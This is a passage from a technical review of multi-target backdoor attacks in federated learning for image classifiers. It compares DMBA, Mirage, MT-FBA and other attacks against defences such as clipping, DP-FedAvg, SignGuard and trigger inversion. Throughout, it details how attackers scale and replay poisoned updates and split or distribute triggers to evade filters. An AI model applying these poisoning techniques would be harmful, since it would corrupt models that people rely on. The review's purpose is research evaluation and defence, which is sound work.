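Attack papers often call an attack "multi-shot" if malicious clients send poisoned updates in many rounds, and "single-shot" if they send only one. Hao and colleagues add "zero-shot", in which nobody sends a poisoned update. They took triggers made while attacking one model and added them to test images for a separate CIFAR-10 model trained without any attack. The triggers worked 77.39% of the time on average, ranging from 63.72% for "automobile" to 88.66% for "truck".

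That model responded to the triggers because they resemble features it had learned from clean images. Researchers usually call such a pattern a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes a model misclassify most of the images to which it is added. "Zero-shot backdoor attack" is a misleading name for this, because nobody had planted a backdoor in the model. The attack is still a threat, and a server could not prevent it by rejecting poisoned updates. But the attacker needs a nearly finished global model and the data of some clients.

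The result also shows that most of the 88.83% success rate was achievable without poisoning. Poisoning added 11.44 points on average, from about 4 for "frog" to 20 for "automobile", and roughly halved the failure rate, from 22.61% to 11.17%. The high success rate without poisoning would explain why MT-FBA did surprisingly well even when only 1% of clients were malicious.

The same question arises for Mirage, whose triggers also imitate the target class. Li and colleagues note that with longer trigger training, Mirage can work after a single attack, much as an adversarial example does, though the effect is less durable. They don't report how the triggers perform on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the 99% success rate depends on poisoning. This is less of a concern for DMBA, because its success rates were often below 8% when its backdoors failed, which suggests that its triggers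 do very little by themselves.

### MulDoor and Dual Model Replacement

The two other methods date from 2024 and are mainly of historical interest here. *MulDoor* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from a different group than Mirage, tried to reduce interference through supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. Applied to triggers, this training should teach the network to treat them as distinct patterns, which directly addresses the problem of overlapping features.

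MulDoor's abstract describes an adversary who compromises one or more clients and inserts several backdoors at once. It reports better results than existing attacks but gives no figures, and it doesn't mention dividing the targets among clients. MulDoor is therefore evidence that researchers had recognised interference between targets by 2024, but it isn't evidence that separate clients can plant separate backdoors.

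*Dual Model Replacement* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used ten participants, one of which planted all three backdoors. Liu and colleagues therefore class the attack as centralised.

The attacker uses a neural network to hide a short message in an image as faint noise. Noise in the left half is the trigger for one label, noise in the right half for a second, and noise in both halves for a third. The attacker trains a complete model on all three triggers in advance. During federated training, the attacker replaces its local model with a blend of this model and the current global model, then scales up the result before sending it. The method's name refers to these two steps as replacements.

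The three backdoors scored 99.60%, 98.93% and 99.86% on CIFAR-10 and 99.70%, 99.21% and 100% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. All three backdoors worked even though the third trigger contains the other two, whereas only one of DMBA's backdoors worked when its triggers overlapped heavily. The triggers in the two tests are too different for a strict comparison, but joint training probably helped. A network trained on all three triggers in the same dataset can learn to predict one target when only the left half has noise and another when both halves do.

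Wang and colleagues made the task easier for the attacker in two ways. The attacker appears to have prepared its model on the full training set, although each participant is supposed to hold only a tenth of it. The researchers also saved whichever round's model did best on the triggered test images, whereas a real attacker can't choose which version the server will deploy. When the honest participants kept a constant learning rate instead of lowering it late in training, attack success on CIFAR-10 dropped by about 60%.

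### Cooperating and rival attackers

| Method | Who cooperates | What each malicious client knows | How the triggers are made | Targets tested | Separate backdoor for each client? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMBA | Clients controlled by one adversary | Its own backdoor, plus samples of all the others | Chosen in advance: selected frequencies in one colour channel | 3 to 18 | Yes |
| Mirage | Nobody | Its own data and backdoor, and the global model | Optimised to resemble the target class | 1 to 5 | Yes |
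| MT-FBA | All malicious clients, through a coordinator | The shared triggers for every class | Optimised by each client, then averaged | 10 or 100 | No |
| MulDoor | Any clients that the one adversary controls | Unclear | Several trigger types, which contrastive learning separates | Several | Unclear |
| Dual Model Replacement | Nobody needs to, as one client is enough | All three backdoors | A neural network hides noise in one or both halves of the image | 3 | No |

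Cooperation seems to matter most when the triggers are fixed in advance. DMBA uses fixed triggers, and its clients need backdoor replay to keep all three backdoors working. Attackers who use A3FL or Mirage optimise their triggers and do not need to share anything.

An adversary who controls several clients could therefore run Mirage on each of them and would not need replay. The adversary would have to optimise the triggers against the current global model during the attack. With DMBA, the adversary can choose fixed triggers before training begins and prepare triggered images without access to the global model.

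Another advantage of central control is that a single adversary can make sure its targets are all different. Real rivals might choose the same label by chance. That would probably help them, because Xie and colleagues found that separately trained pieces of a trigger reinforce each other when they have a common target. Li and colleagues always assigned different targets, so their tests don't cover this case.

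### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which all four methods with published figures were tested. On average success alone, DMBA would come third.

| | DMBA | Mirage | MT-FBA | Dual Model Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR (%) | 95.92 | 98.80 or 99.54 | 88.83 | 99.46 |
| Number of backdoors | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Malicious clients | 3 | 3 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
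| Malicious updates | 9, scaled | About 30, unscaled | About 900, unscaled | 35, scaled |
| Clean accuracy without → with the attack (%) | 77 → 72.97 | Not reported → 92.16 | 90.58 → 89.87 | 85.31 → 84.65 |
| When ASR was measured | At the end of the attack | At the end of the attack window | At the end of training, with the attack still running | In the best round for the attacker |

The update counts for Mirage and MT-FBA are expected values. Each of Mirage's three attackers would take part in about ten of the 100 rounds, and MT-FBA's 30 clients would supply about three of the ten updates in each of about 300 rounds. So MT-FBA sent roughly 100 times as many malicious updates as DMBA, but DMBA scaled its updates. Neither the number of updates nor the number of clients is enough by itself to measure the attacker budget.

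The models also differed before any attack, with clean accuracy on the same dataset ranging from 77% to more than 90%. Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with half the usual number of channels, while the others used the standard version. The data were divided evenly in MT-FBA's main test but unevenly for DMBA and Mirage. A backdoor may be easier or harder to plant in a more accurate model, so one can't simply correct for the difference in accuracy.

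MT-FBA had a harder task because it needed a trigger for every class. An attacker who wanted only three targets could keep the best three from Hao and colleagues' results, which average 93.9%, about five points above the average for all ten. But MT-FBA also had an advantage, because its triggers already reached 77.39% before any poisoning.

Small differences in scoring matter less at these levels. Hao and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class. If they had included these images, and the model had classified them all as the target, the 88.83% would have risen to about 89.9%.

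Persistence is also hard to compare. The Mirage result covers 900 rounds after the attack and the main DMBA result covers 30, but a round does not represent the same amount of honest training in both, because honest clients used a learning rate of 0.01 in the Mirage tests and 0.1 in the DMBA tests. Liu and colleagues also give a separate server learning rate of 0.01 for the DMBA tests. MT-FBA and Dual Model Replacement have no comparable figure, because the attackers never stopped permanently before the final measurement.

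## How defences perform when there are several targets

In most of the DMBA tests, the server simply averaged the updates it received. Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on servers that used one of three defences: ClippedClustering, DP-FedAvg or SignGuard. They give figures for the first two, which weakened most of the backdoors. But in each of those tests, at least one backdoor still worked on more than half of the triggered images.

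### What each defence observes and changes

Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, proposed ClippedClustering. The server first shortens any unusually long update, a step called clipping:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right).$$

The limit $\tau$ is the median length of all the updates received so far. Clipping undoes most of the benefit of scaling but leaves the direction of the update unchanged. The server then compares the directions of every pair of updates using cosine similarity, merges the most similar ones step by step until two groups remain, and averages only the larger group.

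The method works best when honest updates resemble one another, which is less likely when clients have uneven data. Li, Ngai and Voigt tested it with five malicious clients out of 20, against attacks that try to ruin the model's accuracy, not against backdoors. Under one attack with greatly enlarged updates, a CIFAR-10 model reached 78.44% accuracy when the clients had similar data and 31.24% when their data were very uneven.

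*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) introduced DP-FedAvg to provide differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from a model about one person's data. Clipping limits each update to a maximum length of $S$, and the server adds random noise to the average. In the original design the clients clip their own updates. A malicious client could skip this step, so the server has to do the clipping itself to protect against backdoors.

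With $m$ equally weighted clients in a round, the noise on each of the model's weights has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\frac{zS}{m},$$

where $z$ sets the level of privacy and is often about 1. Over $d$ weights, the noise has a typical length of $zS\sqrt d/m$. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so with $z=1$ and ten clients the noise would be about 330 times as long as the longest possible average update. Even with 100 clients it would be 33 times as long. Training could hardly succeed under those conditions. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling about 5,000 users per round.

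Under DP-FedAvg, the CIFAR-100 model in the DMBA tests kept 71.03% accuracy. The noise must therefore have been far weaker than strong privacy would require, and clipping probably accounted for most of the defence's effect. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this combination of clipping and light noise "weak" differential privacy, and found that it reduced backdoors in a handwriting model without hurting overall performance.

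*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents SignGuard, which applies two filters. The first rejects any update shorter than a tenth of the round's median length or longer than three times the median. The second counts the positive, negative and zero values in a random tenth of each update's numbers, groups updates with similar counts, and accepts only the largest group. The server clips the updates that pass both filters to the median length, then averages them.

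Xu and colleagues also tested their defence only on attacks that lower accuracy. It did well against most of them, but sign counts are of little use when positive and negative numbers are almost equally common in an update, as they normally are with ResNet-18. When malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates, the basic version of the defence accepted 39% of the malicious updates and rejected 31% of the honest ones.

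### Results for each backdoor

The 2024 version of *Act in Collusion* gives these results for ClippedClustering and DP-FedAvg.

| Dataset | Defence | ASR of backdoors 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Average ASR | ASR-30 of backdoors 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Average ASR-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.91 / 94.49 / 99.28 | 96.9 | 78.42 / 89.34 / 97.01 | 88.3 |
| | ClippedClustering | 66.02 / 60.09 / 94.12 | 73.4 | 34.03 / 35.79 / 81.78 | 50.5 |
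| | DP-FedAvg | 51.94 / 46.97 / 66.18 | 55.0 | 57.03 / 61.28 / 66.86 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 91.19 / 95.80 / 92.25 | 93.1 | 69.07 / 87.96 / 58.71 | 71.9 |
| | ClippedClustering | 90.16 / 79.67 / 66.85 | 78.9 | 71.55 / 69.32 / 34.73 | 58.5 |
| | DP-FedAvg | 54.19 / 3.61 / 36.26 | 31.4 | 60.59 / 43.79 / 50.99 | 51.8 |
| GTSRB | None | 98.72 / 99.83 / 99.30† | 99.3 | 96.79 / 99.67 / 99.25 | 98.6 |
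| | ClippedClustering | 17.83 / 23.35 / 80.00 | 40.4 | 2.16 / 9.20 / 71.99 | 27.8 |
| | DP-FedAvg | 99.52 / 0.27 / 30.37 | 43.4 | 99.52 / 2.60 / 14.31 | 38.8 |

The dagger marks a correction. The paper's defence table lists success rates of 96.91%, 94.49% and 99.28% for GTSRB without a defence, but these are the CIFAR-10 figures. The values above come from the paper's replay test, which used the same setting. The error doesn't affect the results with a defence.

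The backdoors differed most on GTSRB. DP-FedAvg almost completely removed the second backdoor and greatly weakened the third, but the first still succeeded 99.52% of the time. ClippedClustering reduced the success rates of the first two to about 20% but left the third at 80.00%, so no single backdoor was the hardest to remove. Which one survived may be due to chance, since individual DMBA backdoors also varied a good deal between runs without a defence.

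Such uneven results may arise because ClippedClustering either accepts an update or discards it. If the server accepted all three of one client's malicious updates but discarded most of another's, only the first client's backdoor would survive. Acceptance rates for each malicious client, like those Xu and colleagues published for SignGuard, would show whether this happened.

Under DP-FedAvg, all six backdoors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had a higher success rate 30 rounds after the attack than at its end. The second CIFAR-100 backdoor rose from 3.61% to 43.79%. Backdoor replay by clients that attacked later could have strengthened the earlier backdoors, but not the last one planted. Perhaps clipping and noise left the last backdoor too weak to change many predictions at first, and training by honest clients then disrupted whatever was suppressing it. Measuring success rates only at the end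 of the attack would have made DP-FedAvg look much more effective on CIFAR-100 than it was.

### Gains and costs in clean accuracy

Both defences raised clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the attacked model's accuracy was 52.63% without a defence, 59.36% with ClippedClustering and 71.03% with DP-FedAvg. On GTSRB, the figures were 98.13%, 98.62% and 99.84%.

An improvement is plausible because clipping limits scaled updates, which seem to cause much of the damage to accuracy. However, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried clipping and noise on a word-prediction model, settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Their attack had done little damage, so the defence had less accuracy to restore.

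The accuracy lost to a defence is easier to see when nobody attacks. With very uneven CIFAR-10 data and no malicious clients, Li, Ngai and Voigt measured an accuracy of 62.52% with ClippedClustering and 63.35% with plain averaging. On evenly divided CIFAR-10 data, Xu and colleagues measured 93.03% with SignGuard and 93.16% with plain averaging. Both defences lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With DP-FedAvg on CIFAR-100, the attacked model came within about a point of the clean model's 72%, so the defence can't have lowered accuracy much there either.

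Better accuracy can also hide the attack, because an operator who judged the defence by clean accuracy would conclude that it had succeeded. DP-FedAvg nearly eliminates the 18-point accuracy drop on CIFAR-100 that would have alerted an operator, yet 30 rounds later two of the three backdoors still work more than half the time. On GTSRB, the defended model classifies 99.84% of clean images correctly and still contains a backdoor that almost always works.

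### Whether DMBA withstands the defences

In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot completely neutralise DMBA, noting that the strongest backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had a success rate above 50% a hundred rounds after the attack. The table supports this narrow claim. In each of the six defended tests, the strongest backdoor had a success rate of at least 54%, both at the end of the attack and 30 rounds later.

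The 2026 version claims more broadly that DMBA "remains effective across all settings". This is hard to accept on GTSRB, where each defence left two of the three backdoors below 31%. DMBA's stated aim is for every backdoor to work, so by that standard it failed there. On CIFAR-100 with DP-FedAvg, even the strongest backdoor fell from above 90% to the mid-fifties. By contrast, ClippedClustering barely affected the strongest backdoors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

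The defences also failed if their purpose was to make the model safe to use, because an attacker who wants a car to misread road signs may need only one working trigger. But if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer, it matters which backdoor survives. A trigger that produces "speed limit" doesn't help an attacker who needs "priority road".

The 2026 version adds SignGuard and graphs attack success on CIFAR-10, but gives no table of figures. According to Liu and colleagues, some backdoors kept fairly high success rates after the attack, which suggests that at least some malicious updates passed the filters. Under SignGuard's standard settings, an update more than three times the median length has no effect, so heavily scaled updates would normally fail. Either the scaling was modest enough for some updates to pass, or the server used looser limits.

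Liu and colleagues credit backdoor replay for DMBA's resilience, saying it makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. But they measured cosine similarity only between the malicious clients' own updates. It was negative without replay and positive with it, so the malicious updates became more like each other, which doesn't show that they became more like honest ones. Supporting the explanation would require comparing malicious updates with honest ones from the same round.

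### How to score a partial defence

An average success rate across backdoors can hide the highest rate, which a defender should look at. It can also hide the lowest, which matters most to an attacker who needs every backdoor to work.

Which defence looks better can depend on whether the score is the average success rate across backdoors or the success rate of the strongest one. Thirty rounds after the attack on CIFAR-10, the average was lower under ClippedClustering (50.5%) than under DP-FedAvg (61.7%). But the strongest remaining backdoor worked 81.78% of the time under ClippedClustering, compared with 66.86% under DP-FedAvg.

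Even the highest success rate can understate the risk. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker can test all the triggers on an image in a copy of the model and use whichever works. Let $a_i$ be the success rate of backdoor $i$. The share of images on which at least one trigger works must then lie between

$$\max_i a_i \quad\text{and}\quad \min\!\left(1,\sum_i a_i\right).$$

For DP-FedAvg on CIFAR-100 at the end of the attack, the triggers' average success rate is 31% and the highest is 54%. The share of test images on which at least one trigger works could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on whether the triggers work on the same images or different ones. Researchers could measure this share directly by testing every trigger on each image.

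The highest success rate among the backdoors tends to rise with the number of backdoors, because there are more chances for one to do well, so it gives a fair comparison only between attacks with the same number. A single unusual run can also distort it. A useful report would therefore give each backdoor's success rate, along with the highest and the average, both at the end of the attack and some time later.

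### Defences that look for similar malicious updates

Some defences, such as FoolsGold, detect malicious clients by their unusually similar updates, on the assumption that these clients share a common goal. Clients that plant different backdoors may avoid detection because they train on different triggers and labels. This is a prediction from how FoolsGold works, as the DMBA experiments did not include it.

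Backdoor replay could weaken that advantage. Suppose a server using ClippedClustering receives updates from seven honest and three malicious clients in one round. Suppose also that honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and 0.1 with malicious ones, and that without replay, malicious updates have a similarity of −0.1 with each other. The honest updates merge first. Each malicious update is then closer to the honest group than to the other malicious updates, so two of them join that group before the merging stops. The server averages the nine updates in that group and discards only the third malicious one.

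If replay raises the similarity between the three malicious updates to 0.3, they merge with each other before any of them joins the honest clients, and the server discards them all. Replay helps keep the backdoors from interfering with one another, but in this example it also makes the attack easier to detect.

DMBA avoids the situation in the example because its malicious clients take turns, so a server that compares only updates from the same round rarely receives two malicious ones together. FoolsGold keeps a history of each client's updates, so it could still detect similarities between clients that took part in different rounds. Whether it would in practice depends on how similar the malicious updates are to each other, compared with honest ones, and on how often the same clients return.

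Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one attacker can plant several backdoors at once, but must send a larger update. A strict limit on update size might therefore hinder a single client that plants three backdoors more than three clients that plant one each. If so, dividing the backdoors among clients would help the attacker even when the updates don't look unusual in any other way.

### Defences that reconstruct the trigger

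A server can also examine the finished model for backdoors, without looking at any client's update. In trigger inversion, the defender takes some clean images and searches for a small change that makes the model assign them all to a chosen class. This usually takes a large change, but a small one may be enough if the class is a backdoor's target, because the trigger provides a shortcut. The method in *UNICORN* (2023) runs the search for every label because the defender doesn't know the target. It assumes access to the model and a small set of correctly labelled images.

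Neural Cleanse, an early version of this approach, flags a model if one label has an exceptionally small trigger, as *BEAGLE* (2023) explains. If there are several target labels, each of them looks less exceptional. As a simplified case, suppose that a fraction $q$ of the classes are target labels with equally small triggers and that all the other classes need equally large ones. Each target label then lies

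$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

standard deviations below the mean. With one target among ten classes, the distance is 3 standard deviations. With three targets it is only about 1.5, which many tests for outliers would ignore. With three targets among the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, however, it is about 5.7, so the targets would still stand out.

Neural Cleanse compares each class with the median instead of the mean, which makes it more robust. Even when three of CIFAR-10's ten classes are targets, the median is still a typical clean value, so the backdoors don't necessarily defeat the method. Detection becomes difficult when about half the classes are targets. MT-FBA makes a trigger for every class, which leaves no clean classes for comparison.

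The shape of DMBA's triggers may matter more than their number. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that covers a small area, whereas each DMBA trigger slightly changes pixels across the whole image, so Neural Cleanse could miss even a single DMBA backdoor. *BEAGLE* shows that an inversion method suited to one kind of attack can fail on another. Liu and colleagues did not test DMBA against inversion methods.

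The best evidence on trigger inversion comes from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran repeated competitions for detecting backdoors in finished models. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but could perform poorly when several triggers had the same target label or when a trigger closely resembled ordinary data. Standard DMBA gives each trigger its own label, so the first problem doesn't arise. But its backdoors also worked well when their labels overlapped, so an attacker could use overlapping labels to make inversion harder. The second problem is more relevant to Mirage and MT-FBA, whose triggers imitate the target class.

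If a defender reconstructs one trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, the other backdoors may remain. A defender who expects several targets therefore has to check every label and then repeat the whole search on the repaired model.

### Recent defences

Few defences seem to have been tested on several simultaneous backdoors with different target labels. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no new defence with a clear test of this kind, though some may exist. The results come mainly from papers that propose attacks, including the tests of Mirage with several rival attackers. Tests on split triggers don't measure how defences handle several targets, because all the pieces of a split trigger have the same target.

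*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports separate results for three backdoor tasks in a model trained on Reddit comments. Limiting the size of updates reduced their success rates to about 62%, 60% and 70%. These rates are much closer together than those for DMBA on GTSRB, but they don't show whether one model held all three backdoors at once.

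Combining defences is a more promising idea for mixed attacks. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) does this because different kinds of defence stop different kinds of backdoor, depending on how far the malicious update departs from what the server expects. In tests, an attacker with full information about the system did not defeat its combined defences. The GTSRB results for DMBA give some reason to try this approach with several targets, since ClippedClustering and DP-FedAvg left different backdoors working. If a combination had matched the better defence on each backdoor, the three success rates at the end of the attack would have been 17.83%, 0.27% and 30.37%. A real combination might not achieve this, because both defences already clip updates and their effects may overlap. An attacker could also adapt. Li, Ngai and Voigt designed an attack on their own defence in which each malicious update stays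 just similar enough to the honest ones to remain in the larger group.

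## Which comparisons would show what distribution adds

In DMBA, each malicious client plants a different backdoor, but the same adversary could plant all three from each of these clients, or from just one. Liu and colleagues did not test these alternatives, so their results can't show whether dividing the backdoors among clients helps. Research on split triggers lacked a similar comparison until November 2026, when Lian and colleagues gave the same attackers either the whole trigger or one piece each. They found that most of the advantage earlier papers had credited to splitting came from using more attackers.

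### The missing baseline

Xie and colleagues' original comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers, and later work did not separate their effects. Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one planted by the same attackers. Twelve of the studies also gave no results for the rounds after the attack stopped.

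The gap also affects research on defences, because many papers use the split-trigger attack as a standard test. Lian and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that had run it, 11 of which proposed defences. Four of the 15 did not report how many clients carried out the attack. Eight did not report whether the server picked those clients at random or the researchers forced them into particular rounds, and only one reported whether the updates were scaled.

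### The attacker budget

To make such attacks comparable, Lian and colleagues define the attacker budget as five quantities:

$$\mathcal{B}=(|\mathcal{M}|,\;U,\;P,\;\Omega,\;Q).$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of malicious clients, $U$ the number of updates they submit, $P$ the number of poisoned images used to produce those updates, $\Omega$ the total weight of those updates in the server's averages, and $Q$ the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned images. Two attacks are "update-matched" if they have the same $U$, $P$ and $\Omega$, and "pixel-matched" if they have the same $U$ and $Q$.

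A comparison between a split trigger and a whole one can't match both the number of poisoned images and the total number of trigger pixels. An image with one of four pieces has only about a quarter of the trigger pixels. If both attacks poison the same number of images, the split attack uses about a quarter of the pixels, and if both use the same number of pixels, the split attack needs about four times as many images.

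Papers often report only one part of the attacker's budget. In *SADBA* (2025), Feng, Lai and colleagues judge an attack partly by the smallest percentage of clients the attacker must control, and criticise FCBA for needing many more clients than DBA. But the number of updates the attacker sends also depends on how many rounds each client takes part in. One client in nine rounds sends as many updates as three clients in three rounds each.

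### The same attackers with the whole trigger

Lian and colleagues did 875 training runs in matched sets. The runs in a set had the same clients, division of the data and sequence of sampled clients, so they differed only in the attack. In the main experiment, the server sampled ten of 100 clients per round. Malicious clients took part only when the server sampled them during a window of 200 rounds, and they did not scale their updates. Honest clients then trained alone for another 100 rounds.

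The trigger was four short bars close together in the top left corner of the image. The table gives the average success of the full trigger over five random seeds, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Attack | ASR at the end of the attack window (%) | ASR 100 rounds later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker with the whole trigger | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| Four attackers with the whole trigger | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Four attackers with one piece each | 86.4 | 43.6 |
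| Four attackers with two overlapping pieces each | 88.4 | 56.6 |

Going from one attacker to four added about 36 points at both times. Each client takes part in about 20 of 200 rounds, so four attackers send about 80 malicious updates and one sends about 20. Splitting the trigger among the four attackers made almost no difference at first but subtracted about 10 points later. When each attacker had two pieces of the trigger and shared one with each neighbour, the backdoor lasted about as well as when each had the whole trigger.

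Lian and colleagues measured the effect of extra attackers in 30 combinations of dataset, network, type of participation and time of measurement. In all 30, more attackers gave a higher ASR with every seed, and the average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The largest gains came from tests with 14 attackers instead of four.

Those tests also help explain the results of FCBA, which gives 14 clients different combinations of the trigger's pieces. On CIFAR-10, replacing one attacker with 14 that all used the whole trigger added 48.7 points at the end of the window and 58.2 points when measured later. Giving the 14 attackers FCBA's combinations instead added only another 1.0 and 9.1 points. Much of FCBA's large lead over DBA on GTSRB therefore probably comes from its ten additional clients.

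Lian and colleagues also repeated the original DBA schedule, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. A hundred rounds later, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had injected the whole trigger once, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' result. But four attackers who each injected the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. When a single attacker injected the whole trigger four times, it came within 6.1 points of those four. In this test, the number of injections mattered much more than the number of clients that sent them.

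### The position of the pieces

Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Lian and colleagues moved the same four bars from the top left corner to the four corners of the image. A hundred rounds after the attack, the split trigger's success rate was 16.6 points higher than the whole trigger's, whereas in the compact layout it had been 9.6 points lower. With the bars eight pixels apart, the split trigger led by 3.8 points. Moving the bars to the corners raised the split trigger's success rate by 28.5 points and barely changed the whole trigger's.

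With the corner layout, splitting also did better on a second network, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, though its lead on GTSRB was only 2.6 points. Across all the tests where both attacks had the same opportunity for tuning, splitting changed the average ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

That range excludes some much larger losses. On small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), the split attack trailed by up to 56 points in the compact layout and by about 63 in the corners. Lian and colleagues had chosen two local training passes over the data to suit the whole trigger, and this was often too few for the pieces. With six passes, the compact split trigger did slightly better on average than the whole one. They did not repeat the corner test with more training.

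An experiment's layout or training settings can favour either attack. This applies to the DMBA tests too, because Liu and colleagues chose the doses of poisoned and replayed images based on their experience with replay. An attack that puts every backdoor on every client might need different doses, so a fair test would tune them separately for each attack.

### Single pieces that work as triggers

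The models did not learn the pieces as parts of one trigger, although Xie and colleagues described them that way. Lian and colleagues tested every combination of pieces on the finished models. The best single piece typically had 86% of the full trigger's ASR in models trained on separate pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. One piece alone reached an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, and none of the 60 needed all four pieces.

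A split attack in effect plants several triggers that share a target label. DMBA differs mainly in giving each trigger its own label, so a version of DMBA with one shared label is a natural baseline for measuring interference.

### Tests against defences

Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past defences that examine updates. Lian and colleagues tested three of these. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to the others. FLAME groups the updates, clips them and adds noise. FLTrust weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes from its own clean data. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all three held every attack below 3%. The CIFAR-10 results are below.

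| Defence | ASR with the whole trigger (%) | ASR with one piece each (%) | Malicious updates accepted, whole / pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 / 3.6 |
| FLAME | 27.7 | 8.8 | 21.8 / 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 20.6 | 6.6 | 63.5 / 58.2 |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5 | 60.7 | 100 / 100 |

The success rates are easier to interpret alongside the acceptance rates. FLTrust accepted more than half of the malicious updates but gave them little weight, while Multi-Krum rejected nearly all of them.

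Lian and colleagues also tried to repair finished CIFAR-10 models using 100 clean images. Removing inactive parts of the network or retraining on the clean images left the backdoors in place. Retraining against a trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse lowered ASR to between 12% and 58%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. In no model did this repair remove the full trigger and leave a working piece behind. In the corner layout, however, the split backdoor still had an ASR of 58.4% after the repair, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger.

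The pieces probably weakened together because they had a common target label. Backdoors with different labels might not.

### Split triggers in BackFed

In BackFed, Dao and colleagues had already compared split and whole triggers with equal numbers of attackers. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, the server sampled clients at random, and the assembled trigger had as many pixels as the whole one. Over the last 30 rounds of the attack, ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 37.8% for the split trigger and 58.2% for the whole one. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client has one writer's characters, ASR averaged 0.2% for the split trigger and 65.2% for the whole one.

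These results do not isolate the effect of splitting either. Each poisoned image in the split attack contained only one piece of the trigger, so the whole-trigger attackers put more trigger pixels into training overall.

Dao and colleagues attribute the weak results to random sampling. In the original experiments with repeated attacks, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, and Dao and colleagues found that the split attack improved under that condition. Lian and colleagues found only partial support for this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger was 0.6 points behind at the end of the attack with random participation and 0.5 points ahead when all the attackers took part in every round. On a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, having all the attackers take part in every round reduced the gap from 53.8 points to 20.5.

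The failure on FEMNIST could also have come from too little local training. Dao and colleagues also used a small network there, and pieces in a compact layout often failed on such networks until the attackers trained for longer.

### How far these results apply to several targets

Neither group tested DMBA, and all of these split-trigger experiments used one target label. With three labels, an additional attacker may damage existing backdoors instead of reinforcing them, so the size of the gains Lian and colleagues measured can't be carried over to attacks with several targets.

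Lian and colleagues also limited their experiments to patch triggers, plain images and five seeds per setting. They designed the layout tests after seeing the main results and call them exploratory. Moving the bars to the corners changed both their spacing and their position in the image, so it is unclear which made the difference.

The method of changing one thing at a time while holding the attacker budget fixed does carry over. Lian and colleagues list four ways a coordinated attack can fail: part of the trigger never reaches training, the updates look suspicious, the backdoor fades, or the targets interfere with one another. They note that researchers rarely measure this interference against a single-target baseline with the same attackers.

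### A matched comparison for three backdoors

Comparing five attacks would fill this gap. Each would use the same three triggers and consist of nine malicious updates, sent in the same nine rounds with the same scaling. Each batch of 64 images would include 14 poisoned ones, as in the DMBA tests.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Updates per client | Poisoned images per batch | Target labels | Did Liu and colleagues run it? |
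|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client with all three backdoors | 1 | 9 | 5, 5 and 4, in rotation | 3 | No |
| Three clients with all three backdoors each | 3 | 3 | 5, 5 and 4, in rotation | 3 | No |
| One backdoor each, with replay (DMBA) | 3 | 3 | 8 own, 3 and 3 replayed | 3 | Yes |
| One backdoor each, without replay | 3 | 3 | 14 own | 3 | Yes |
| One trigger each with a shared label, without replay | 3 | 3 | 14 own | 1 | No |

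If the clients' datasets are the same size, each trigger appears in a third of the poisoned images in all of these attacks. The comparison can therefore match both updates and trigger pixels, which is impossible when the attackers split a trigger.

#### One client or three

The first two attacks differ only in how many clients send the nine updates, so any difference in their results would show the effect of adding clients without adding updates. The single-target result suggests this effect would be small, since one attacker who injected four times did almost as well as four attackers.

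Three clients have three sets of local images, which could make the backdoors more reliable. The effect might also depend on the training method, because Dao and colleagues found that two methods for making backdoors last longer worked differently depending on whether the malicious clients had the same data.

In practice, controlling more clients also lets an attacker submit updates faster. If the server samples 10% of clients in each round, one client needs about 90 rounds to submit nine updates, while three clients together need about 30. A second version of the experiment, with random sampling and a fixed attack window, would measure this advantage. The first version has to force the clients into the chosen rounds, because random sampling would make the number of updates vary.

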